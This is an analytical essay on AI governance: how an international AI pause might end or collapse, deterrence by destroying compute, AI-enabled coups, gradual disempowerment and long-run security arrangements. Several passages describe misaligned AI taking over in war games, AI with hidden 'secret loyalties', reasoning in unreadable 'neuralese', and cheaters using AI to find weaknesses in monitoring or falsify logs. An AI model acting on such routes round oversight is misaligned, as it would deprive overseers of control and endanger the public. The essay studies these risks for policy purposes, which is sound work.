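Some critics of *AI 2040* think the greater danger is that officials will see the evidence clearly and explain it away. The scenario itself lists, among the ways it could fail, regulators who defer too much to companies and leaders who underestimate risks because they want to go ahead. These critics want everyone who judges the evidence to accept a public standard of conduct that includes admitting mistakes and reporting findings that embarrass their own side. The usual reply is that the plan relies on incentives rather than good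 character, since each side can destroy the other's newest chips if the deal breaks down. That threat may deter deliberate cheating, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a doubtful alarm is real.

Automatic rules would help more than either. The MIRI draft already has one, which keeps chips off if inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing. This gives operators a strong reason to explain strange results quickly, and no official has to accuse a foreign government before the chips are shut off. But a hostile inspector could easily use the rule to shut down a rival's data centres, so the parties would need to agree on how much doubt justifies a shutdown and how long one can last before an independent review.

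## How a pause ends, or breaks down

A pause can end because its members agree that AI is safe enough to develop further, or because the agreement collapses before then. Preparing to resume development safely can make a collapse more dangerous, because the compute that helps researchers make AI safe would also help a government race to superintelligence if it abandoned the agreement.

### How long agreements last

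Arms control is the usual precedent for an AI pause. The START treaties lasted for decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years, but both broke down for political reasons, and better inspection equipment would probably not have saved either. Tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of New START in 2023, as *Introducing Plan A* notes, and a new US president withdrew from the Iran deal.

Kokotajlo worries about similar events. In his July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he mentions a war over Taiwan and a new president who is keen on AI. His team has run about 100 war games, around ten of which began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like the one in *AI 2040*. Those games went much better on average than the rest. But in roughly two games, players restricted compute without finding out what companies were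 doing with it, and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. A few games run by the team that wrote the plan are weak evidence about real governments, though the Iran deal makes it easy to believe that a new administration would reverse course.

If an agreement has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it has an 80% chance of surviving the 11 years from 2029 to 2040. If the yearly risk is 5%, its chance of surviving is 57%. Nobody knows the right figure for an AI agreement, and the two nuclear precedents suggest very different ones.

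### Why a collapsed deal could be worse than none

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks the compute accumulated under *AI 2040*'s plan could make a collapse disastrous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge wooden structures to study it. If the fire then got in, it would spread much faster than before.

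In the scenario, compute grows by about 0.7 factors of ten a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. Another year at that rate and six slower years add roughly another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the explosion would have taken a year in 2030, then after k tenfold increases it takes:

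1 year / 5ᵏ

Two tenfold increases in compute make the explosion 25 times faster, and four make it 625 times faster. These results depend heavily on the factor of five. Kokotajlo's rough rule that ten times more compute makes AI research three times faster gives longer times, although he may be estimating something slightly different. Some delays also remain however much compute is available, such as waiting for the result of one experiment before designing the next. If such waiting makes up a share w of the original year, the explosion takes w + (1 − w)/5ᵏ years after k tenfold increases. The last column of the table assumes w is 10%, an invented figure.

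| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Five times faster per tenfold | Three times faster per tenfold | Five times faster, but 10% is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days | 37 days |

The explosion that finishes in under a day is the least believable part of Davidson's argument, because it assumes that almost nothing would delay researchers. But even 37 days would leave little time to negotiate a new agreement or correct an alignment mistake.

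Unused algorithms can also accumulate. Companies publish new methods, and the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A government that left the deal could use all the banned methods at once. More companies and countries also acquire enough compute to start a fast intelligence explosion. Each has a reason to move first if it suspects that another is about to, so the overhang makes a collapse of the pause both more likely and more dangerous.

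How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. Let d be the risk of catastrophe with no deal, s the risk if the deal holds, and f the risk if it collapses into a fast race. The deal reduces the total risk only if its chance of collapsing is below:

(d − s) / (f − s)

To use invented figures, someone who puts these risks at 75%, 15% and 95% should accept the deal if its chance of collapsing is below 75%, so even a 70% chance would be acceptable. With risks of 10%, 5% and 50%, the threshold is only 11%. Davidson's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who expect a shortage of compute to prevent a fast explosion without a deal, since in their view *AI 2040* could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

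### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040* addresses this problem, which Davidson raised when he read a draft, with mutually assured compute destruction, the arrangement of switches and foreign sites that lets each side destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. Countries keep their pre-deal level of compute in storage, out of each other's reach.

The new chips stop working unless they regularly receive a coded message from the rival country. The sites in Mongolia and Canada are a backup in case someone finds a way around the code. Kokotajlo doesn't want China to have to fire missiles at data centres near Washington, because that could easily start a world war. He thinks some governments would gladly host the data centres in return for money, a share of the compute and some influence over AI.

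Davidson doubts that countries would notice a violation quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a delay of several days could be too long. A cheating government could keep copying its model weights and new algorithms to a safe place, so that it would start the next race ahead even after losing its data centres. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests building safeguards into AI systems worldwide to block this work, but inspectors need to study the same weaknesses to fix them. Kokotajlo expects research transparency to help, because rivals would see activity logs in real time instead of waiting for an auditor's monthly visit. This would work well against open violations, but less well against a government that has learned to falsify its logs.

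Countries also have to destroy the chips in time, but the cheating government might already have disabled the switches and be ready to fly in troops to defend its data centres. Banning each country's armed forces from going anywhere near its own data centres would help. The arrangement gets harder with more than two powers, since the United States might have to rely on China to destroy some of Europe's compute. If China and Europe cheated together, the United States might be unable to stop them.

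Davidson's greatest doubt is whether leaders would actually attack a country that cheated. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Here, the attack is the punishment for cheating, so fear of retaliation discourages the innocent side from carrying it out. The attack would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since otherwise the cheating country could soon replace its data centres. By then, these could make up most of the physical economy.

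The threat to destroy the compute becomes less credible as the overhang grows. A leader who weighs only the loss from destroying the compute (E) against the loss from an AI catastrophe (D) will act if the chance of catastrophe is greater than E/D. If the economic loss is 1% as bad as a catastrophe, a 2% chance of catastrophe is enough for the leader to act. If the economy comes to depend on AI so much that the loss is 20% as bad, the leader will tolerate a 19% chance.

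Kokotajlo replies that the consequences should be severe, so that nobody threatens to destroy a rival's compute over a tariff. He accepts that a US president could call other countries' bluff after some real progress on alignment. He thinks the others would hold back only if they thought things would probably turn out fine, and that the world would still have benefited from several years of slower progress. But a 19% risk, as in the example, could still count as "probably fine". The extra years are a benefit if a race was coming anyway, but this won't persuade someone who thinks there would have been no fast explosion without the deal.

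Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide when to destroy the data centres, without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. Governments would also have to trust AI with this power while researchers are still trying to find out whether AI can be trusted.

Collapse of the deal would also affect who wins a later race. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20%, compared with 80% and 8% before the deal. Destroying the new compute would leave China with a tenth as much as the United States, rather than more than half as much, which gives China another reason not to destroy it. If the new compute survives, China enters the race much stronger than it was in 2029, with algorithms as good as anyone's. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would lead to a single global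 dictator, but thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this danger.

### Limiting compute instead of algorithms

Governments could avoid most of the overhang by banning new data centres and chip factories, then letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, competitors would first have to build the extra compute, which takes time. Davidson leans towards starting this way. Kokotajlo calls it a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it.

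He still prefers to let compute grow, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that much of the risk of misalignment comes from new kinds of AI rather than larger versions of familiar ones. Plentiful compute lets developers use safe but inefficient designs. For example, current models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read. Future ones might reason more efficiently in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. If the readable design needs ten times as much compute, developers without that much would have to accept slower work to keep using it.

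Better algorithms would also help covert projects. Developers could partly prevent this by choosing algorithms that work only at large scale, or by designing their software and chips to work well only with each other. But some useful ideas would probably still leak.

Davidson's best argument for limiting compute first is that it lets governments change their minds later. If algorithms prove too dangerous, they can allow more data centres. If they build the data centres first and then discover that mutual destruction won't work, they will be very reluctant to demolish something so valuable. The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because governments that switched would still have the better algorithms, which would make a later collapse faster. Limiting compute is the better first step for governments that doubt they would ever destroy their own economies, as long as they can also keep algorithmic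 progress slow.

### What the extra time is for

How long a pause needs to last depends on who is supposed to solve alignment. The table uses 11 years if expert-level AI does the research, as in *AI 2040*; 20 years if humans do it (the period in *A Narrow Path*); and 40 years if the plan relies on human enhancement.

| Use of the pause | Assumed length | Chance of lasting if 2% risk of collapse a year | If 5% a year | Main objection |
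|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research by expert-level AI | 11 years | 80% | 57% | People may be unable to check the work |
| Research by humans | 20 years | 67% | 36% | It may be too slow, with no advanced AI to study |
| Human cognitive enhancement | 40 years | 45% | 13% | Cleverer people may build superintelligence sooner |

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one author says that if expert-level AI needs longer to solve alignment, the same scenario could take more years. If people can't safely contain expert-level AI, they would have to pause at a lower level of capability. This flexibility is useful, but the AIs doing the research would then be less capable, so the pause would be longer.

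Some supporters of a halt would use the time to make people more intelligent. One participant in the discussion asks readers to imagine that everyone's IQ were 45 points (three standard deviations) lower. People might then build superintelligence without ever noticing the danger. Similarly, people 45 points above today's level might see solutions that nobody can see now.

Participants in an online discussion put most hope in genetically selecting or editing embryos. One expects this to work within a couple of decades, and another thinks it very probably could add 30 IQ points in the first generation. Editing adult brains looks much harder. A participant who once wrote an optimistic proposal for it now thinks it would need major breakthroughs. Brain implants are also speculative. These are all opinions, and none of the participants cites a human trial.

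Even if the embryo methods worked tomorrow, the children would take more than 20 years to become researchers. If the methods take 20 years to develop, the first enhanced researchers would start work more than 40 years from now. One of the scenario's authors thinks that raising the whole world's intelligence by 45 points is almost impossible in less than 30 years and very unlikely even in 60.

The same author points out that many people already racing to build AI are highly intelligent, so enhanced people might race faster. Supporters of enhancement expect most enhanced people to oppose the race and find better ways to prevent it. Either could be right. Greater intelligence would help with a hard scientific problem, but we have much less reason to think it would stop governments and companies from competing. Enhancement is therefore a reasonable project for a halt that is already stable, but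 it is too slow to be the main purpose of a halt that might collapse within 20 years.

### What evidence would justify a restart

The clearest evidence would be a mathematical proof that a new system will accept correction, but researchers might never find one. Without one, they would have to combine a record of successful predictions, an explanation of why their methods should work on more capable systems, and tests by people who want the methods to fail. Kokotajlo compares this to a trial, with a company's rivals arguing that its next system is dangerous.

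People could also ask AI systems whether to end a pause. Alexander would do this once there are systems that people are very sure they can trust. But companies may ignore the advice. In one of Kokotajlo's war games, AI systems at several companies warned that they probably could not align their successors and recommended a pause, but the chief executives ordered them to go faster because competitors might win.

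Written rules could make such warnings harder to ignore. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends setting risk thresholds beyond which development must stop and letting either technical staff or leaders trigger an emergency pause. An international agreement could give staff a similar role before a restart, for instance by requiring a public answer to every serious objection they raise.

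Governments also need to know when more waiting stops being worthwhile. Let Rₜ be the risk of catastrophe if they restart in year t, and let h be the yearly risk of catastrophe from waiting, including the collapse of the deal. Another year is worth waiting if:

Rₜ − Rₜ₊₁ > h × (1 − Rₜ₊₁)

Suppose the initial risk from AI is 20% and waiting carries a 0.5% risk each year. If research reduces the remaining AI risk by a quarter every year, governments should restart after nine years, when that risk is 1.5%. If research reduces it by only a twentieth each year, they should restart after 16 years, when it is still about 9%. The formula treats the speed of research as fixed, but governments facing the second case should try to speed up safety research before they accept a 9% risk. Governments would also have to estimate Rₜ, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

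### Who would decide

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that the plan explains how countries could destroy each other's compute but not how they would settle a disagreement before that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. This could be very valuable, but it would undermine pre-release safety tests. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

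The critic argues that international agreements are supposed to limit this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization does with its procedure for settling disputes. Governments would hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to a rival without knowing what would happen between a complaint and an attack. They might also worry that a rival would attack for an unrelated reason. China, for instance, might gain from destroying both sides' compute if its economy depended less on AI chips. And while radar can detect a missile launch, governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous.

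One of the authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought its choice was best. The author offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and argued that transparency and mutual destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each case. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the critic's point that governments may refuse to sign without a procedure. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that anyone could check the evidence behind a ban because it would be public. Public evidence would make a bad decision easier to criticise, but somebody would still have to make the decision.

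Slow decisions could be as dangerous as bad ones. A participant in the launch discussion imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics suspect the dataset has made the company's AI more capable, but the American safety agency has only 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it acts, European and American companies have copied the method. The participant doubts that such regulation could slow progress more than twofold. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous, and he says people who are very afraid of this should prefer a shutdown.

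Three independent expert panels could reduce the danger. Suppose each panel wrongly approves 20% of unsafe systems and wrongly rejects 20% of safe ones.

| Approval rule | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One panel decides | 20% | 20% |
| Two of three panels agree | 10% | 10% |
| All three panels agree | 0.8% | 49% |

Real panels would probably share some blind spots, so the benefit would be smaller. Even so, requiring all three to agree makes sense for superintelligence, because a wrongful approval may be impossible to undo, while a developer who is wrongly rejected can apply again. The panels should have to review rejected systems on a fixed schedule and publish their reasons, or the rule could easily make the pause permanent.

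### A pause that never ends

Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment. But a pause can also outlast the reason for it. A government might veto a restart because it expects to lose the competition that follows, or officials might fear blame for an accident more than blame for delay. Stopping all progress also makes a covert project more dangerous. Kokotajlo notes that under a slowdown, legitimate projects can adjust their pace to stay ahead of a covert one, but not too far ahead, because it will steal some of their ideas.

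Alexander warns that opposition to new technology has caused poverty and death, and that too much of it can trap a civilisation in pessimism and zero-sum thinking. The dangers he thinks could grow during a long delay include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling birth rates, worsening politics and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). If these dangers were the only consideration, he thinks a delay of decades would be justified, but not one of centuries. AI frozen at expert level could still help with some of them, so they are a stronger argument against halting at today's level than against a long pause in the late 2030s.

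The participant who proposed dismantling the chip industry would wait much longer, hoping that by 2126 the United States and China could be as friendly as France and Germany are today. Another participant replied that delaying enormous economic growth by 100 years seems more than twice as bad as delaying it by ten. If people value benefits 2% less for each year they have to wait, a ten-year delay loses 18% of the value and a 100-year delay loses 87%. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would reject that discount and care mainly about whether waiting makes catastrophe less likely. A century of better relations might do that, but governments would have to maintain the pause through many changes of leadership without knowing whether it would work.

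## What can still go wrong when AI does what its operators intend

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that solving intent alignment could still leave other problems unsolved. They disagree with the many people who expect superintelligence and think the hard part would then be over because operators could ask the AI to solve everything else. Some problems will arrive before AI is capable enough to solve them, and the people causing a problem may own the most capable AI.

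Six hurdles remain even if the method works perfectly. AI that obeys its operators makes several of them worse.

### Developers who leave the solution out

An alignment method will probably cost time, compute or performance, and a developer in a close race may not want to pay. Let u be the company's chance of winning the race if it uses the method, and s its chance if it skips the method. If the company considers losing the race as bad as a disaster, it will use the method only if it thinks the risk of disaster from skipping it is greater than:

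1 − u/s

In a hypothetical example where using the method cuts a company's chance of winning from 50% to 35%, the company would knowingly leave it out if it put the risk of disaster without it below 30%. A company that cared more about avoiding disaster than about winning would have a lower threshold. A few people would even misalign AI deliberately, as the creators of ChaosGPT tried to do shortly after GPT-4 came out.

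A developer that loses control of its own AI would probably be among the first victims, which gives it a reason to use any method that works for keeping control. That reason is probably enough for a large company that has a cheap method and sees the danger clearly. It is less likely to be enough for a company that doubts the danger, or for the many smaller developers who could build such systems years later, when compute is cheaper. A plan therefore has to make the method available to everyone, require developers to use it, and give inspectors a way to check that they have.

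### Weapons and cyberattacks

The company that runs an AI model can instruct it to refuse dangerous requests from customers, such as for help making a weapon. That protection disappears if terrorists steal the model, or if the operator is a government that wants the weapon.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about engineered diseases that spread faster than natural ones, resist treatment and kill almost everyone they infect. They think a single release could kill most people on Earth unless societies had prepared thoroughly. They also calculate that enough insect-sized armed drones to target every living person would fit in one large aircraft hangar. (They mistakenly halve each drone's volume, but with the correct volume, 8.2 billion drones would still just about fill the hangar.) Cyberattacks would also become more tempting, because a hacker who breaks into an automated army can turn its weapons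 on their owner as well as disable them.

Defenders will have AI as well, and some of the protection is simple. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, track new diseases and install far-UVC lamps indoors to guard against airborne germs. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect very rapid technological progress to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years. One reason to agree is that even if AI designed a better lamp in an afternoon, people would still have to manufacture it and fit it in millions of buildings. A plan needs to get such equipment into place and restrict access to the dangerous capabilities until then.

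### Seizures of power by the people in charge

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials who can refuse an order or change sides. If AI does those jobs and obeys the dictator, nobody is left to refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors:

- **Personal loyalty.** A head of government or company replaces human staff with AI that obeys the leader rather than the law.
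- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody builds a hidden allegiance into AI systems, which armies and governments then adopt without knowing about it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or develop weapons that nobody else can match.

None of these requires the AI to be misaligned with the people behind the coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would probably come earlier than a takeover by AI. A system too weak to seize a country for itself could still help an already powerful president or chief executive do so.

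Very fast growth could help such a group keep its advantage. In one of their examples, two economies follow the same path, with output at time t equal to e^(t²), but one economy is a single unit of time ahead. The ratio between them is:

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader's economy is about 20 times larger than the follower's at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2, even though the follower has made no mistakes. Real economies may never grow this way. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between the two economies would stay constant given the same head start.

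Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers and governments to agree on rules against AI helping with coups and to build them into AI systems. Independent experts would test the systems for secret loyalties. Several groups would have access to the best AI, and no single person could command enough military AI to take over.

These safeguards change what alignment should mean, because an AI that refuses to help its operator with a coup isn't simply doing what its operator wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president should do when the president gives an order that might be unconstitutional. If it refuses whenever it has a slight doubt, the government may be unable to act in an emergency. If it refuses only when it is certain, a clever legal argument may persuade it to help with a coup. Somebody also has to write the rule,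 and anyone who can secretly change it has the power it was meant to limit.

Almost nobody wants a coup, which is the best reason for optimism. Courts, rival companies, foreign governments and the AI companies' own staff could resist one. But their power to do so depends partly on the coup's leader still needing people. A plan should therefore require military AI to obey offices and laws instead of individuals, and arrange for outsiders to test it before armies rely on it.

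### When states and markets stop needing people

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment in 2025. In their scenario, AI replaces workers and later makes most business decisions. It also produces most of what people read and watch, and it may exploit their psychological weaknesses. Governments come to rely on AI officials and become efficient but less democratic. They argue that institutions have served people fairly well largely because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that institutions' incentives change once that need ends.

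Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that waits for human approval loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind one that automates them. Each decision can make sense for the person making it, even if almost everyone dislikes the eventual result. Losses of income and political influence also reinforce each other, since people with less money have less influence, and a government that can ignore them has less reason to protect their incomes.

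Davidson gives the strongest reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies and land, and AI could invest on their behalf. Governments could tax the income AI systems earned. People with money would also decide which culture to pay for. A few dozen leaders of states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to coordinate. Davidson thinks that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

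He adds that it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions away from well-aligned AI, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

Defenders of the original argument have several answers. Income from property depends on a state that protects property. People who live entirely on their investments can't earn back what they lose, as workers can. Culture also shapes what people want, so being able to pay for it may not give them much control over it. And the AI inside a ministry or corporation may serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has almost no say over them. That example has a weakness, since English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so the loss was obvious at the time.

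Davidson's reply to the claim that every human would lose power is persuasive, but he accepts that power could become concentrated among business executives, officials and people who own capital. Someone with no wages, property or political influence would gain little from a few hundred other humans still being in control.

Davidson also tries to build the strongest case he can that everyone could lose power, though he finds it much more plausible that some people would keep it. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Their AI doesn't try to seize power, but it isn't fully aligned either. People get used to letting AI spend resources on its own worthless projects, and they prefer AI that doesn't warn them about this. To use invented figures, if those projects start with 5% of the world's resources and the ratio between their share and everyone else's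 rises by 10% a year, they would reach half of all resources after about 31 years. Davidson doubts that alignment would stay imperfect for so long, because millions of superintelligent systems would be working to improve it. The scenario also partly departs from the assumption that intent alignment is solved.

A different criticism is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, organising and resisting. He cites the military historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it.

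Jedlička also warns that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank. He calls such a break in social life a "social singularity". Resistance could prevent a slow loss of power, but it could also cause serious conflict, in which case a plan that assumes an orderly transition would fail.

Past movements often had leverage because employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers. If AI does that work, people can no longer gain leverage by striking or refusing to fight. They have a much better chance of pushing back while they are still needed, so a plan should use that time to give them income and political rights that don't depend on their work. The citizens' dividend in *AI 2040* is a start, but if a future government can cancel it, people also need the power to prevent that.

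### War over an approaching lead

A country that fears a rival will become overwhelmingly powerful may attack while it still can. Intent alignment makes this fear more reasonable, since a rival whose AI works as intended is more likely to succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse call one version of this problem Thucydides' Trap, in which a leading power goes to war to stop another from overtaking it. Defensive technology can be just as provocative. If a nuclear power is about to build an effective missile shield, its enemies may feel pressed to strike before the shield is ready. Deterrence by sabotage is meant to manage this fear but could also start a war.

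Two rational governments could go to war even if both would gain from a deal, because one of them might break the deal after it gets superintelligence. Suppose the weaker country has a 30% chance of winning a war now, and the war would destroy a third of what they are fighting over. Its expected share from war is 0.3 × 2/3, or 20%, and the stronger country's is about 47%. Both would do better by agreeing to split everything 25% to 75%. But once the stronger country has superintelligence, nothing forces it to hand over the promised 25%. If the weaker country expects to end up with 5%, it has a reason to fight now.

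The possible gains from AI are a strong argument against fighting, because a well-managed transition might make everyone so rich that a smaller share would be worth more than victory in a destructive war. AI might also help countries keep their promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries programming their automated armies to obey a treaty, with each able to verify that the other has done so. This would work only if they could build and check such systems before one country became strong enough to ignore the other. A plan must therefore include a binding promise to share the benefits and respect other countries' independence, made while the leader still has something to fear from breaking it.

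### Decisions that arrive faster than institutions can make them

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925–2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States launches the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

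People's thinking wouldn't speed up as much as technology. If it did, nothing important would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second comparison, in which the technology of the past century arrives at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Their forecast rests on the growth of research effort. Human effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work grows hundreds of times faster. The effect could appear suddenly. If human effort stays constant at 1, and AI effort starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold each year, total effort rises from 1.01 to 1.1 in the first year and from 2 to 11 in the third.

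| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 450% |

Governments that tracked only total research effort would see little change in the first year, then have perhaps a year of clear warning. Progress would rise more slowly than effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields like mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade covers technology as a whole, and physical bottlenecks could make it wrong.

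AI advisers could help officials keep up, but institutions have delays that better advice can't remove. During the Covid pandemic, US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' notice. Such rules exist for good reasons, and a government that drops them in a hurry may make worse decisions or let one person make them all.

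An enforced slowdown deals with this hurdle most directly. Without one, some decisions must be made in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, according to the company's own measure, which is slightly different from that trigger. Governments would therefore need to decide soon what should happen when the trigger is reached.

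### What people can leave to aligned AI

It would be wasteful to work now on every problem that AI may raise. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, for example, years of searching for drugs by hand may add very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who work at Forethought, recommend early preparation in three cases:

1. The problem will arrive before AI that can solve it.
2. The chance to solve it will close before such AI arrives.
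3. Work now would make AI's help arrive sooner, improve it, or give more people access to it.

An opportunity can be lost for several reasons. Early laws and customs may become hard to change, and treaties and new institutions can take years to set up. People may also be willing to share power only while they don't know who will end up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. If the benefit to a country rises with the square root of its share, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble only 0.2. A country that has already won has no reason to accept the deal.

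AI-enabled coups meet all three conditions, so governments can't safely leave the problem until later. Someone could attempt a coup with AI much weaker than superintelligence. If the coup succeeded, the new rulers would control the superintelligence that might otherwise have restored the balance of power. The chance to prevent a coup also ends early, because a general ban is easiest to pass before anyone knows who would gain from breaking it. AI researchers can still refuse to work for a reckless company, but they lose that leverage once AI does their jobs. Early rules about access would also help determine whether superintelligent advice reaches legislatures, courts and the public, or only a president and a few executives.

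Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. Davidson would mostly leave it until later, because people would have time to understand a slow problem and much better AI to help them. The people losing power would also have strong reasons to act. He is probably right to postpone detailed solutions. Nobody in 2026 can design a good tax system for an economy run by superintelligent AI, and an early attempt might do harm.

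But the chance to secure people's basic political and economic rights may disappear long before the problem becomes severe. People whose work is still valuable can bargain for a share of the future. Once they depend on a state dividend, the state can decide how much bargaining to allow. It would be sensible to establish the rights early and leave the details of taxes, ownership and regulation to be settled later by people with better advice.

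The other hurdles also divide into parts that need early action and parts that can wait:

| Hurdle | Settle before superintelligence | Leave until better AI can help |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who leave the solution out | A duty to use it and inspectors who can check | Cheaper versions of the method |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Protective equipment and limits on access | New treatments and more secure software |
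| War over an approaching lead | A promise to share benefits, with a way to enforce it | The exact division of new resources |
| Decisions that arrive too fast | Triggers, emergency rules and trained officials | Most new laws and technical standards |

People can sometimes postpone the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement missions beyond the Solar System for the time being, so that nobody claims other star systems before people have had good advice on how to share them. A slowdown in AI similarly delays decisions that would be hard to reverse while people and AI systems work on the easier ones.

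Some critics think work on these six hurdles distracts from alignment. The hurdles matter only if misaligned AI does not take over. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 90% should therefore spend most of their effort on alignment or on stopping superintelligence, while someone who puts it at 10% will find the hurdles relevant in 90% of possible futures. Even so, the same negotiators will probably draft rules on training, inspections, military AI and access, and they could include provisions against coups with little extra effort. Adding those provisions would be much harder after one government or company had an obedient superintelligence.

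## Turning temporary safety into lasting security

Even if alignment works, nobody uses AI to seize power, and the world gets through the arrival of superintelligence, somebody could still start a dangerous project in 2060 or 2160. They might use cheaper computers and better algorithms, or a technology that nobody has thought of yet. Somebody else has to be able to stop them. The last two steps of a complete plan are hard to separate because whoever can stop such projects for good also holds much of the final authority.

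### Dangers nobody has invented yet

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it unless people take extraordinary precautions. In his "easy nukes" example, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries.

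The remedy depends on who would cause the disaster. If one person could destroy a city, police would have to notice the preparations and step in before the attack. If a new weapon favoured whichever state struck first, the world would need global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement they badly wanted to break. Bostrom thinks having both capacities would make it safe to keep developing most technologies.

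Making people less violent would help surprisingly little. The number of people who must want to misuse a new weapon before it causes a catastrophe might be anywhere from one to a million. Halving the number of would-be attackers prevents the catastrophe only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. Halving covers about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six orders of magnitude, halving removes 5–10% of the risk, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

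The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right, a permanent system of control would have serious drawbacks and few benefits. Bostrom accepts that the case for such a system is only as strong as the probability that his hypothesis is true.

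### Four possible end states

| End state | What stops a later dangerous project | Likeliest failure | How people could correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent treaty | Inspectors find it and member states act together | A member leaves, or the technology becomes too cheap to track | Members renegotiate |
| World authority or dominant power | One body bans it everywhere and polices the ban | Bad rulers capture the body | Only from inside |
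| Balance of powers with strong defences | Defences limit the damage and other states respond | Someone invents an attack that nobody can block | States copy more successful neighbours |
| AI guarantor | AI blocks the gravest actions | Hidden goals or badly written rules | Only if the AI accepts amendments |

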